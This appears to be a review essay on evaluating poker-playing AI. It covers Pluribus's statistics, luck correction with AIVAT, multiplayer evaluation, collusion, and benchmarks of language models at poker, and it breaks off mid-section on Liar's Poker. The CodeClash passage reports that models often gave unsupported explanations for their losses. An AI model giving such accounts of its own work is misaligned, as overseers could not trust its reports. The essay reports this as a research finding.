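Pluribus lost chips in its match against five professionals at a time. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives the raw result as a loss of 70 mbb/game over 10,000 deals, with a standard error of 88. Brown and Sandholm reported a win of about 48 mbb/game because they corrected the score for luck. The raw result is too noisy to contradict theirs, because a player with that true win rate would do at least as badly as Pluribus did in about 9% of matches of this length.

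### The two experiments

*Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes a match between Pluribus and thirteen professionals, all of whom had won at least \$1 million at poker. On each of 12 days, five of them played against one copy of Pluribus, and the researchers drew the seats at random. Most played four tables at once, at a total of about 180 deals per hour, with no time limit on decisions. The professionals knew which player was Pluribus but knew one another only by aliases. The aliases stayed the same throughout, so players could keep track of each opponent's habits.

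The professionals shared \$50,000. Each earned \$1 per deal, plus or minus up to 60 cents depending on their results after a correction for luck.

In the second experiment, one professional faced five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias split the 10,000 deals evenly, because one person would have taken too long to play them all, and both played at home. Each received \$2,000, and whoever did better received another \$2,000. Such a prize can tempt the player who is behind to gamble, but Brown and Sandholm argue that it did not here, because they corrected the scores for luck and neither man knew the other's score.

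| Match | Deals | Pluribus's advantage (mbb/game) | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| One professional, five copies | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| Elias's half of the second match | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson's half of the second match | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if Pluribus had no real advantage. Researchers in this field usually require a value below 0.05, and both matches met that standard. Ferguson's half of the match did not meet it on its own, but Brown and Sandholm had designed the experiment to test the two players together.

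### How AIVAT removes luck

The correction, a version of AIVAT (the action-informed value assessment tool), replaces the result of each deal with a score that has the same average but varies less. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) tested the tool on two-player poker.

Part of the luck comes from the cards. Suppose Pluribus is all-in for a pot of \$20,000 with one card to come, and 33 of the 44 unseen cards would win. It will collect either \$20,000 or nothing, with an average of \$15,000. AIVAT subtracts \$5,000 from the result if a winning card comes and adds \$15,000 if a losing card comes, so the score is \$15,000 either way.

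Pluribus also chooses its actions at random, which adds more luck. Suppose it bets a third of the time and checks otherwise, and an estimate made beforehand values its position at \$300 after a bet and at zero after a check. The average is \$100. If Pluribus bets and eventually wins \$950, its score is

$$950 - 300 + 100 = 750$$

In general, if $x$ is the result, $a$ the chosen action, $e(b)$ the estimated value after each possible action $b$, and $\sigma(b)$ the probability of that action, the score is

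$$x - e(a) + \sum_b \sigma(b)\,e(b)$$

The same formula applies to cards, with the probability of each card in place of $\sigma$. AIVAT uses it for every card and for every decision Pluribus made, working backwards from the end of the deal.

The correction averages zero even if the estimates are wrong. Suppose the value after a bet should have been \$600 instead of \$300. The average would then be \$200, so the correction would be −\$400 a third of the time and +\$200 otherwise, which still averages zero. Bad estimates leave more luck in the score but do not favor either side. For the same reason, players cannot raise their average score by adapting their play to the estimates.

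AIVAT also considers the other cards that Pluribus could have held. Its opponents could not see its cards, so they would have acted the same way whatever it held. Suppose only two hands fit what happened, and Pluribus was equally likely to receive either. It would always have bet this way with the first, which wins \$2,000, and half the time with the second, which loses \$1,000. Whichever it really held, AIVAT starts from the weighted average:

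$$\frac{1 \times 2000 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-1000)}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}} = 1000$$

Burch and colleagues measured how much each part helps, using a million deals of heads-up no-limit hold'em that a simple program played against itself.

| Scoring method | Standard deviation per deal (big blinds) |
|---|---|
| Chips won or lost | 13.0 |
| Correcting for the cards | 10.6 |
| Also averaging over the program's possible hands | 8.0 |
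| AIVAT | 4.0 |

Using estimates from a very coarse version of the game, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68%, so a match needs about a tenth as many deals for the same precision. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, the method removed even more of the luck when researchers used it with DeepStack.

In the match with five copies of Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm also replayed every deal with a sixth copy in the human's seat and subtracted the copy's result from the human's. The copy has no advantage over five copies of itself, so its average result is zero, and subtracting it removes only luck. If the human and the copy acted identically and both folded in the first betting round, the deal counted as zero.

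### How many deals the correction saves

The standard error of an average over $N$ deals is the standard deviation per deal, $s$, divided by $\sqrt{N}$. Reaching a given standard error therefore takes

$$N = \left(\frac{s}{\text{standard error}}\right)^2$$

deals. In the match against five professionals, a standard error of 25 over 10,000 deals implies a standard deviation of 2,500 mbb, or 2.5 big blinds, per deal. Brown and Sandholm estimate that AIVAT reduces variance, the square of the standard deviation, by a factor of about nine. Without it, the standard deviation would have been about 7.5 big blinds, and the same precision would have taken

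$$\left(\frac{7500}{25}\right)^2 = 90{,}000$$

deals. At the same pace and rate of pay, that would have meant 108 days of play and \$450,000 for the players.

The raw standard error of 88 suggests a larger saving in this match. It implies a standard deviation of 8.8 big blinds per deal, which would have required about 124,000 deals. This standard deviation is close to a typical figure for human six-player games. *Proposal for 6-player no-limit Texas Hold'em event at 2016 ACPC* (sganzfri, 2015) gives that figure as 90 big blinds per 100 deals, or 9 per deal, and takes it from a poker blog.

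Even corrected scores remain noisy. The players went 13 deals over the planned 10,000, and Brown and Sandholm left the extra deals out of the result. Including them would have raised Pluribus's win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/game, because Pluribus gained about 33 big blinds in those 13 deals, even after the correction.

### Why the professionals have no reliable scores

AIVAT requires the probability that a player would take each action with each possible hand. Brown and Sandholm had these probabilities for Pluribus but not for the human professionals, and most of the deals a professional played barely involved Pluribus. For each professional, they could only subtract an estimate of how much the dealt cards were worth, which removed much less of the luck.

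The resulting standard errors ranged from 86 mbb/game, for a player with 9,121 deals, to 515 mbb/game, for one with 488 deals. The first of these players finished 142 mbb/game ahead, which taken alone would just pass a one-tailed test at the 5% level. But if none of the 13 players had any real advantage or disadvantage, there would still be about an even chance that at least one would pass. Brown and Sandholm drew no conclusions about individual players.

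In the first match, Pluribus won 47.7 mbb/game, so the five humans at the table lost an average of 9.5 each. Pluribus was therefore better than the average of its opponents, but it may not have been better than the best of them, because one weak player losing heavily could make several others profitable. The match with five copies of Pluribus compares it with individuals more directly, but only with two.

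### How strong the evidence is

A one-tailed test checks only whether Pluribus was better than its opponents. A two-tailed test also counts equally large losses, which doubles the p-value to 0.056 for the match against five professionals, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and to 0.028 for the match with five copies of Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm had a reason to use the one-tailed test, since they wanted to know whether Pluribus was stronger, but a conclusion that depends on this choice is fragile. The two matches together are much more convincing, because if Pluribus had no advantage in either, results at least this good on average would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

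The calculation assumes that every deal is an independent sample from the same distribution. This is the usual assumption in the field, though Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that it may not be exactly true, because people can change their strategy as they learn.

AIVAT can be abused by choosing its value estimates after seeing the results, as Kim and Sandholm showed with the published Pluribus deals. One set of estimates made all 13 humans and Pluribus each appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other sets, they could "prove" that any player had won and also that the same player had lost. Researchers must therefore fix the estimates before the match. Kim and Sandholm state that the 2019 results were correct and that they know of no study that broke this rule.

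The published deals are not enough to check the win, however. Without Pluribus's action probabilities, Kim and Sandholm could correct only for the cards. An established method gave a loss of 98 mbb/game (standard error 85). Their own method, which gives less weight to deals whose value estimates are uncertain, gave a loss of 22 (standard error 75). Neither result rules out a win of 48. They report that the weighting reduces the number of deals needed by 43% compared with an unweighted version, but that version was noisier than simply counting chips. Compared with counting chips, the reduction is about 27%.

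The professionals also had little time to find weaknesses in Pluribus. The most active played for about 50 hours, and half of the 13 played 2,560 deals or fewer, or about 14 hours. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 after first losing to them, and suggest that this happened because the programs' methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. Pluribus has no such guarantee in six-player poker either, and it never changes its strategy, so any weakness would remain. Knowing which player was Pluribus helped its opponents somewhat in looking for one, but the experiment does not show how it would do against people who had studied it for months.

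Brown and Sandholm reset every player's stack to 100 big blinds, the usual buy-in, before each deal to keep the deals separate samples. In an ordinary game, stacks carry over from deal to deal, and some players soon have much more to bet than others. With equal stacks, nobody could be all-in for less than an opponent, so side pots never arose. The experiments show that Pluribus can handle very large bets against several opponents, but they do not test the decisions that unequal stacks create.

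### Results depend on the other players

With three or more players, a program's score depends on who else is at the table. Abou Risk and Szafron held a tournament of three-player limit hold'em with seven programs, three of which ignored their cards. Every program played against all 15 possible pairs of opponents.

| Program | Average result (mbb/game) | Rank by average | Rank by elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
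| CFR, two groups of hands per round | 530 | 1 | 3 |
| CFR, 16 groups, shorter training | 333 | 3 | 2 |
| CFR, 16 groups, longer training | 341 | 2 | 1 |
| Poki, the 2008 competition winner | 327 | 4 | 4 |

The program with two groups came first because it won so much from the three programs that ignored their cards. Ranking by elimination repeatedly removes the program with the lowest average and recalculates the others' averages without it. When only the three CFR programs remained, the two with 16 groups won 50 and 48 mbb/game, and the one with two groups came last. In a second tournament, which had no programs that ignored their cards, both methods gave the same ranking.

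Both rankings are valid. The average shows who profits most from a particular group of opponents, while elimination favors programs that do well against strong ones. The evidence on Pluribus covers 15 professionals and copies of itself. Since Brown and Sandholm did not release the program, nobody else can test it against other opponents.

### No single measure of weakness

In a two-player game, researchers can avoid this problem by calculating how much a perfect opponent would win from a program on average, as they did for Cepheus. No opponent can win more than that from the program on average.

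There are at least two ways to extend this measure to several players. One is to calculate how much any one player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. That gain can be zero even for a program that loses heavily when two opponents change strategy, as in the coin game where two players always choose heads. The other is to find the group of opponents that would win the most from the program. Those opponents would be working together, so this would mainly measure how well the program withstands collusion.

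In 2010, even the first calculation was impractical for three-player limit hold'em because it required a separate run of CFR for each seat, and a single run took months. Abou Risk and Szafron added that the result would not show how strong a program is against two arbitrary opponents, and they used tournaments instead.

### Collusion

Two players can cooperate against a third by sharing information about their cards. In the game with an ace, a king, a queen and a jack, a player with the king must usually worry that an opponent has the ace. If a partner signals that they hold it, both can keep raising, because the third player cannot win. Sharing cards reveals less in hold'em, where knowing a partner's two cards on the river reduces an opponent's possible hands from 990 to 903. Partners can also coordinate their bets, for example by taking turns to raise until the player between them folds.

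Collusion is against the rules of poker, and Brown and Sandholm asked the professionals not to collude intentionally. The copies of Pluribus could not conspire, because they neither knew who their opponents were nor adapted to them. But all five copies had learned by playing against copies of themselves, so their strategies may have fitted together in ways that hurt an outsider. No experiment separates this effect from skill. Pluribus was the outsider in the match against five professionals, so the two experiments are more useful together than either is alone.

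Collusion is a practical concern in competitions, where one team may enter several programs. Waugh (2014), in *2015 three-player Kuhn competition*, warned entrants that two coordinated programs can take advantage of one that plays its part of an equilibrium. In its 2009 three-player events, the Annual Computer Poker Competition ignored all matches with two programs from the same team.

### Designing a fair contest

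The competition added a multiplayer event in 2008, according to AAAI, which hosted it. With three players, it could remove much of the luck by replaying each deal in all six possible seating orders. This gives every program the same cards in the same position, with its two opponents in both possible orders. The organizers of the 2009 events played 110 matches of 1,000 deals in each of the six orders, for a total of 660,000 deals. They ranked the programs both by average result and by elimination, using the same results for both rankings, so no extra play was needed.

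Replaying matches averages out luck only if the deals vary. In *ACPC 2016*, Waugh (2016) had to withdraw results because extra matches meant to separate the top four programs had all used the same sequence of cards. The software had received random starting numbers in the wrong format.

This design requires many more games with six players. There are 720 possible seating orders, and ten entrants can form 210 groups of six, so playing a single deal with every group in every order would take 151,200 games. Rotating the players around the table takes only six games per group and gives each player each seat's cards once, but each player always has the same neighbors.

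In 2015, the competition's organizers and entrants discussed a six-player no-limit event. Burch (2015), in *ACPC*, wrote that the event might still use some form of replayed deals but "almost certainly" not every seating order. Burch also suspected that differences in skill would be harder to detect, because four of the six players can fold without paying a blind. If each program averaged seven seconds per deal, six programs could take 42 seconds, and 100,000 deals at one table would last about 49 days. Most players fold early, which would shorten the match, and sganzfri suggested a limit of two seconds.

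*Call for Participlation* (Waugh, 2015) did not list the event for 2016, but it did list three-player Kuhn poker. Programs can play this small game quickly, so researchers can collect far more deals than they could in hold'em. Three-player Kuhn poker had been the only event in 2015, when Waugh wanted entrants to use it to study ways of learning about opponents that would need too many deals or too much computation in three-player hold'em.

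## Testing language models at the poker table

Unlike Pluribus, which learned one game by playing against itself, language models such as GPT and Claude learned from enormous amounts of text, including poker books and forums, so they can explain strategy well. To test whether they can also play, researchers let a model choose every action in a game, ask it questions that a solver has already answered, or have it write a program that plays.

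Letting the model play is the most direct test, but models are slow and expensive to run, so samples are small. Provost and colleagues ran 5,000 deals with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, which cost \$1,915 and took 636 hours of running time.

### Six models at one table

In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) seated six language models together for no-limit hold'em, with starting stacks of 100 big blinds. At each decision, a model received its cards, the community cards, the stacks, the pot odds and a short history of recent actions. The same six models played 500 deals at each of ten tables. Yue and colleagues did not correct the scores for luck.

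| Model | Average win (mbb/game) | Standard deviation across tables | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 318 | 424 | 134 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 279 | 535 | 169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 222 | 713 | 225 |

The standard errors in the last column are the standard deviations divided by $\sqrt{10}$, because there were ten tables. First and third place are only 96 mbb/game apart, less than the standard error of any of the three averages, so 5,000 deals are too few to rank these models. Only Gemini's average is more than two standard errors above zero.

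The other three models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-max) must have lost what these three won, an average of 273 mbb/game each. A player who folds every hand at a six-player table loses 250 mbb/game. DeepSeek came close to folding every hand, with a fold rate of 90.5%.

In one published deal, Gemini won the pot despite a mistake in its reasoning. It held an ace and a six of the same suit, and after the turn the community cards were the queen of diamonds, the four of hearts, the seven of clubs and the six of diamonds. Gemini bet half the pot, citing a small pair and a possible flush. It had the pair, but could not make a flush because only diamonds appeared twice on the table, and the six of diamonds was among them, so Gemini's cards had to be of another suit. Both opponents folded to the bet. In the same deal, DeepSeek justified a raise before the flop by citing its "late position", although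 it was the second of six players to act.

Yue and colleagues also added two simple programs to the table, one that always went all-in and one that always folded. Over 1,000 deals, the all-in program lost 33 big blinds per deal and all six models made money. The models folded between 80% and 90% of their hands, which Yue and colleagues interpret as a sensible response to the all-in player. But the table had grown from six players to eight, which is a reason to fold more often regardless of how the opponents play.

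### Stacks that carry over

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) is closer to an ordinary cash game. Ten players start with 100 big blinds each and play 100 deals. Stacks carry over between deals, and a player who loses everything is out of the game. The models therefore face unequal stacks and side pots, which never arose in the Pluribus experiments.

Vals AI tested 17 models over 20,000 deals and rated them with TrueSkill, a Microsoft system that estimates skill from the order in which players finish. New players start at 1,000. GPT-5.2 came first with 1,132, and DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning switched on, scored 1,090. The first ten models played each of ten fixed sequences of cards in ten different seating orders to reduce the effect of luck. Models added later played at least 50 games.

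These are still small samples. Vals AI warns that the winner in one seating order went out early in another, and that the same model's final stack varied widely with the cards. GPT-5.1 placed seven positions below GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 then placed first. Luck could explain much of that movement, and small gaps in this ranking mean little.

Vals AI also compared how different models played the same pair of aces, with results ranging from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467. The model with the best result started the deal with 209 chips and called a raise to 120, which left it with 89. It then tried to bet 150, which it described as about a third of its stack, and predicted that it would have 59 chips left. Because table stakes limit a bet to the chips a player has, it was betting all 89. Vals AI nevertheless praised the earlier call for preserving the model's stack.

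A public tournament on PokerBattle.ai drew more attention than its sample size justified. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, nine models played no-limit hold'em with blinds of \$10 and \$20 and bankrolls of \$100,000. SweetSoftPillow's summary in *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists OpenAI's o3 first, with a profit of \$36,691 after 3,799 deals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won \$33,641 and Grok \$28,796, while Llama 4 lost its whole bankroll.

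If results varied by about nine big blinds per deal, as is typical in human six-player games, luck alone would typically move each total by about \$11,000. The results therefore don't settle the order of the top three, though luck is unlikely to explain Llama's loss. TechRadar reports that most of the models had trouble with bluffing, position and basic arithmetic.

*LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) reports an even stranger result from a smaller test. Six models played heads-up matches of 1,000 deals, and GPT-5.2 won 1,433 mbb/game, about twice what its opponents would have lost by folding every hand. Such a result is stronger evidence that the opponents played badly than that the winner played well.

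Replaying deals would be an easy way to remove some of the luck. Softmax runs a poker ladder for AI players that deals each shuffled deck twice, moving the players halfway around the table in between. Two players therefore swap cards, but in a six-player game each player gets the cards of the player three seats away, so much of the luck remains. The ladder also resets all stacks before every deal.

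### Heads-up against a near-equilibrium program

The most precise scores come from heads-up play against GTO Wizard AI. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 deals with stacks of 200 big blinds and corrected the results with AIVAT. The models had no calculators or other tools. The table gives selected results in mbb/game.

| Player | Chips won or lost | Corrected for luck | Standard error |
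|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −263 | −160 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | +291 | −178 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +209 | −204 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −304 | −308 | 23 |
| Grok 4 | −857 | −600 | 77 |
| Program that always folds | −631 | −646 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | −1,731 | −1,362 | 131 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished with more chips than they started with, so without the correction they would have appeared to beat one of the strongest poker programs in the world. With it, both clearly lost. The first three models are too close to rank. Grok 4 did no better than folding every hand, within the margin of error, and GPT-4 did far worse. Since GPT-4, losses have fallen by almost 90% in less than three years.

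Some of the remaining losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misread its own hand about 2% of the time, usually by treating two cards of different suits as suited or the reverse. The mistake generally happened before the flop and then affected the rest of the deal. GPT-4 made cruder errors. It once described a table with three fives as five of a kind and concluded that the players would probably split the pot.

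GPT-5.3 also gave away information through its bets. When an opponent raised before the flop, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its best hands and called with nearly everything else. An opponent who noticed this could fold to every reraise unless they had a strong hand. Provost and colleagues found that the models seemed to look for the best action with the cards they held, without considering how they would play the other hands in their range.

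GTO Wizard AI does not try to exploit such habits, so a professional who had studied GPT-5.3 could probably win more from it than this program did. Still, the test clearly separates GPT-4 from later models. The blogger weyxie therefore goes too far in arguing, in *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, that doing reasonably well against a near-equilibrium program is not very difficult and so reveals little.

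Google DeepMind's poker contest gives models more room to adapt, because they play one another. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, says it aims to test whether models can infer opponents' hands and adjust to their styles. The contest is also heads-up, so it cannot test how a model handles several opponents at once.

### Whether rules, training or tools help

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave language models expert advice during play. A conventional program classifies the situation by the cards, the position and the betting so far. It then retrieves the advice that human experts wrote for that situation, removes the actions the advice rules out and lets the language model choose among the rest.

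The program also gives most types of hand a budget for betting and another for calling. Larger bets use up more of the budget, so a medium-strength hand that has called one big bet may have too little left to call a second. The budgets help the model follow a consistent plan across betting rounds, and they account for bet sizes, which models otherwise often handle badly.

Li and colleagues tested the method against GTO Wizard AI in April and May 2026, with at least 5,000 deals per player and the same luck correction. The figures are in mbb/game, with one standard error.

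| Player | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| Rules with no language model | | −132 ± 19 |

The improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are both more than twice their standard errors, but the improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 could be luck. Always taking the first action the rules allowed, with no model involved, worked as well as GPT-5.5 did without the rules. GPT-5.5 with the rules did better than this baseline by 75 mbb/game, with a standard error of 28. The two Claude models with the rules also did better than the baseline, but by margins that could be chance.

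Part of the benefit probably comes from the model not having to read the cards. Li and colleagues cite a deal in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven, with two more fours on the table, and described its hand as king-queen with no pair. Under their method, the conventional program identifies the hand and gives the model the result.

All three models with the rules lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is indirect. The models never played Slumbot, and Slumbot's match against GTO Wizard AI took place in 2022, possibly against a weaker version. The rules cover only heads-up play, and Li and colleagues leave games with more players to future work.

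Training on poker has produced less certain gains. Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Hold'em Poker on Slumbot benchmark agent* lists results against Slumbot for two language models trained for the game. SpinGPT won 134 mbb/game over 30,000 deals, with a 95% margin of error of 129, so its advantage is barely distinguishable from zero. PokerGPT won 158 mbb/game over 10,000 deals, with a margin of 49. That margin implies a standard deviation of 2.5 big blinds per deal, compared with 13 in the tests of AIVAT for heads-up play without luck correction. Unless PokerGPT's result was corrected for luck, its margin of error is probably much too small.

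In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate good play and then rewarded it for individual steps. The model's explanations began to sound more professional, but its actions remained inaccurate. They then trained a model, ToolPoker, to query a CFR solver for its actions. They report that ToolPoker played almost as well as the solver in Leduc hold'em and limit hold'em, falling slightly short because it sometimes made errors in calling the tool.

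ToolPoker's results therefore mostly measure how well the solver plays and how well the model uses it. In a game with several opponents, the solver has no guarantee, so a model that relies on it would have none either.

### Questions with known answers

Testing models on fixed questions removes most of the luck, because every model faces the same situations and no hand is played out. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers with a solver's on 11,000 decisions in no-limit hold'em. GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and models from the Llama and Gemma families all fell well short of optimal play. Training on such questions raised scores considerably.

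Models with higher scores also won more when they played one another, which suggests that the questions measure something useful. But a match between a trained model and GPT-4 showed the limits of learning from solved examples. Zhuang and colleagues concluded that models would need more advanced training methods to play well. Provost and colleagues add that hand-picked situations cannot cover everything a player meets in a full game.

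A question about a single decision also cannot show whether a model mixes its actions correctly, a problem weyxie raises. In the Kuhn poker example, the first player should bet with the jack one time in three. If a test accepts any action that an equilibrium strategy sometimes takes, a model that always bets the jack will get full marks. In a real game, an opponent with the queen could call every bet and break even, instead of losing a chip on average.

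When several players are involved, the answers themselves may also be wrong, as with Yi and Yi's reference strategy for multiway pots.

### Writing a program that plays

Language models can also write programs that play poker, and these programs play quickly enough to make large samples practical. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had eight models compete by writing programs for six games, including no-limit hold'em. In each tournament, two models each started with a simple working program and revised it before every one of 15 rounds. The two programs then played 1,000 simulations, and both models received the logs. Each pair of models played ten tournaments per game.

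| Model | Elo rating in poker |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,599 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,429 |
| o3 | 1,277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,248 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,233 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 978 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 945 |
| Grok Code Fast | 886 |

The rating gap between the top two means that GPT-5 should win about 73% of its tournaments against GPT-5 mini. The number of tournaments limits the precision of the ratings, because a model writes a different program each time. With 70 poker tournaments per model, the typical error in a rating is at least 40 points, so the order of o3 and the two Claude models is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rating across all six games but came fourth in poker.

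In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar contest with six programs at each table. The models had five rounds to improve their programs, and each game lasted 1,000 deals, according to *huskyholdem bench*, the project's documentation. The score was the total money won. Claude Sonnet 4 came first, although it placed fifth in the CodeClash poker ratings. The two contests included different models and different numbers of players, so the results don't show which difference affected its rank. The best programs generally played a balanced or aggressive style, while the weaker ones were more defensive.

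Yang and colleagues also examined how models revised their programs. They used GPT-5 to classify the models' work and checked its classifications against human judgments of 100 cases. The results cover all six games. For every model outside the Claude family, more than 65% of rounds included changes that neither the logs nor any test supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsupported explanations for its losses in 17% of rounds. It tested its changes in 56% of rounds, the highest share of any model, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about a fifth.

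The models also did worse after a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of those after a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to change a failing strategy. Part of the drop is unavoidable, however, because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent.

Their poker ratings come only from two-player contests, but they also ran six-player contests in Core War, a game in which small programs compete for control of a computer's memory. The winner changed from one round to the next 48% of the time with six players, compared with 18% in two-player contests. If the same is true of poker, ranking models at six-player tables will take many more rounds, even when their programs can play thousands of deals with little computing power.

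## Why researchers use these games as severe tests

Billings and colleagues began their 1998 case for poker with a complaint about chess. The year before, IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov by analyzing 200 million positions per second. The group thought this only confirmed that brute-force search works for some problems, which researchers had expected for decades. They wanted a game that resembled financial trading, business negotiation and forecasting, and they matched six features of such problems to features of poker.

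| Feature of the problem | How it appears in poker |
|---|---|
| Imperfect knowledge | Players cannot see their opponents' cards |
| Several competing agents | Many players compete for the same pot |
| Risk management | Players choose how to bet and live with the consequences |
| Modeling other agents | Players look for patterns in an opponent's play and exploit them |
| Deception | Players bluff and vary their style |
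| Unreliable information | Players have to allow for their opponents' deceptions |

Billings and colleagues warned that simplifying poker, for example by using only two players or restricting the betting, could remove the activities a researcher wants to study. Their program, Loki, played at full tables but played limit poker, so it avoided only the first simplification.

Chess-style search fails in poker, but Brown and Sandholm say a different kind of search was the most important improvement that made six-player poker AI possible.

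Korb and colleagues based their case for poker on its uncertainty. A player does not know which cards will come, which cards the opponents hold or how those opponents tend to behave, and has to combine judgments about all three well because good decisions are very sensitive to them. Korb and colleagues also pointed out that probability theory grew out of betting. They preferred stud to hold'em because hold'em players share all the face-up cards, so only an opponent's behavior gives specific information about that opponent's hand. In stud, a program has to combine each opponent's visible cards with their betting.

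Brown and Sandholm made the broadest claim, that most strategic interactions in the real world involve hidden information and more than two players. They mention auctions, cybersecurity and pricing as areas where people already apply ideas about equilibrium. An auction with five bidders has both features, since each bidder knows only their own valuation. But these shared features do not show that a program good at poker would also bid well. The three arguments better support the narrower claim that poker exposes certain kinds of mistake.

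### What would make the test severe

A test is severe if a method with a serious flaw would probably fail it, and fail visibly. In poker with several opponents and table stakes, the flaws to look for are treating the opponents' hands as independent, assuming fixed bets and relying on two-player theory.

Mistakes about bet sizes lead most clearly to losses in this game. Schnizlein and colleagues' program, which rounded unfamiliar bets to sizes it knew, lost heavily even to an opponent that ignored its own cards. Limit poker could not have revealed this flaw because its bet sizes are fixed.

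Treating hands as independent has less consistent effects. It can make a program fold good starting hands, but Loki made the same assumption after the flop and still won against people on the internet. The severity of the test therefore depends on the opponents as well as the rules.

Reliance on two-player theory is the hardest weakness to test with these games, because programs that relied on it have played well. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is no longer guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium when there are three or more players, yet Pluribus and champion three-player programs used it. Either CFR works well in games its theory doesn't cover, or this particular flaw does little harm in hold'em.

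Sandholm told Scientific American that he had never expected to see Pluribus's victory in his lifetime. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who was not involved, said that two-player techniques had already worked fairly well with three players, but that it was unclear whether they would be enough to reach the highest professional level. Their comments show that failure seemed possible beforehand, but not that hold'em tests play against several opponents at once. If most hands soon come down to two players, hold'em may test this only weakly.

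### How often only two players remain

*Beyond Reasoning*, the 2025 paper on Liar's Poker, raises this objection. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues made it in 2020 in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, adding that the ban on collusion further reduces the effect of having many players.

Neither paper reports how often it happens. Dave (2015), a hobbyist blogger, simulated 100,000 five-player deals of hold'em and counted how many players remained at each stage. The percentages below are shares of all deals.

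| Stage | Deals that reach it | With two players | With three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flop | 81% | 47% | 34% |
| Turn | 49% | 38% | 11% |
| River | 31% | 24% | 7% |

In the simulation, two players contested 58% of the flops and 78% of the turns. These figures are rough, because the simulated players were probably far from optimal and could make only one pot-sized raise per round. That limit made it cheaper to stay in, so flops with three or more players would probably be less common among strong players.

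How often three or more players see the flop depends heavily on the style of play. Suppose each of six players independently stays in with 30% of hands. Of the flops that at least two players see, 44% would have three or more players. If the players stay in with only 20% of hands, the share falls to 29%. Real players do not decide independently, since one player's raise makes the others more likely to fold.

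Some research leaves out the harder situations. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) uses a six-player game, but in every decision it evaluates after the flop, only two players remain.

All the players are involved in the first betting round of every deal, which partly answers the objection. Pots with three or more players are not rare either, since they made up a third of the deals in Dave's simulation.

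Pluribus's win rate is an average over all deals. A program could play badly whenever three players saw the flop and make up for it in the other deals.

### Liar's Poker keeps everyone involved

Players cannot fold in Liar's Poker. Each player receives a private row of digits, originally the serial number of a dollar bill, and the players bid on how many times a digit appears across all the rows. A bid of "four 2s" claims that the rows contain at least four 2s. The next player must challenge the bid or make a higher one, which names a larger count or the same count of a higher digit.

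Bidding can stop only when all the other players have challenged the same bid. The bidder may then keep that bid or raise it, but only once. When the players reveal their digits, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and pays each of them one unit if it is wrong. Players who challenge stay in the game because someone else may bid again, and their digits count towards the total either way.

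Suppose three players each have three digits from 1 to 3, and one of them holds two 2s and a 1. A bid of four 2s is correct if the other six digits include at least two more. If all digits are equally likely, the probability is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^6-6\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5=\frac{473}{729}\approx 65\%$$

The bidder can win or lose two units, so the bid looks profitable if both opponents would challenge it. But an opponent who has just bid on 3s probably holds fewer 2s, unless that bid was a bluff. The bidder has to make this judgment about both opponents, and neither drops out.

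*Beyond Reasoning* describes Solly, a program that learned this game by playing billions of hands against itself. Its training method comes from DeepNash, a program for the two-player board game Stratego. Like Kubíček and colleagues' poker program, Solly learned with a penalty for straying from a reference strategy. The method is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium only in two-player games. The researchers chose it over CFR because the three-player game has about $10^{17}$ states. Solly does not search during play or adapt to its opponents.

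Solly's human opponents had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s. The table gives Solly's winnings in units per 100 hands.

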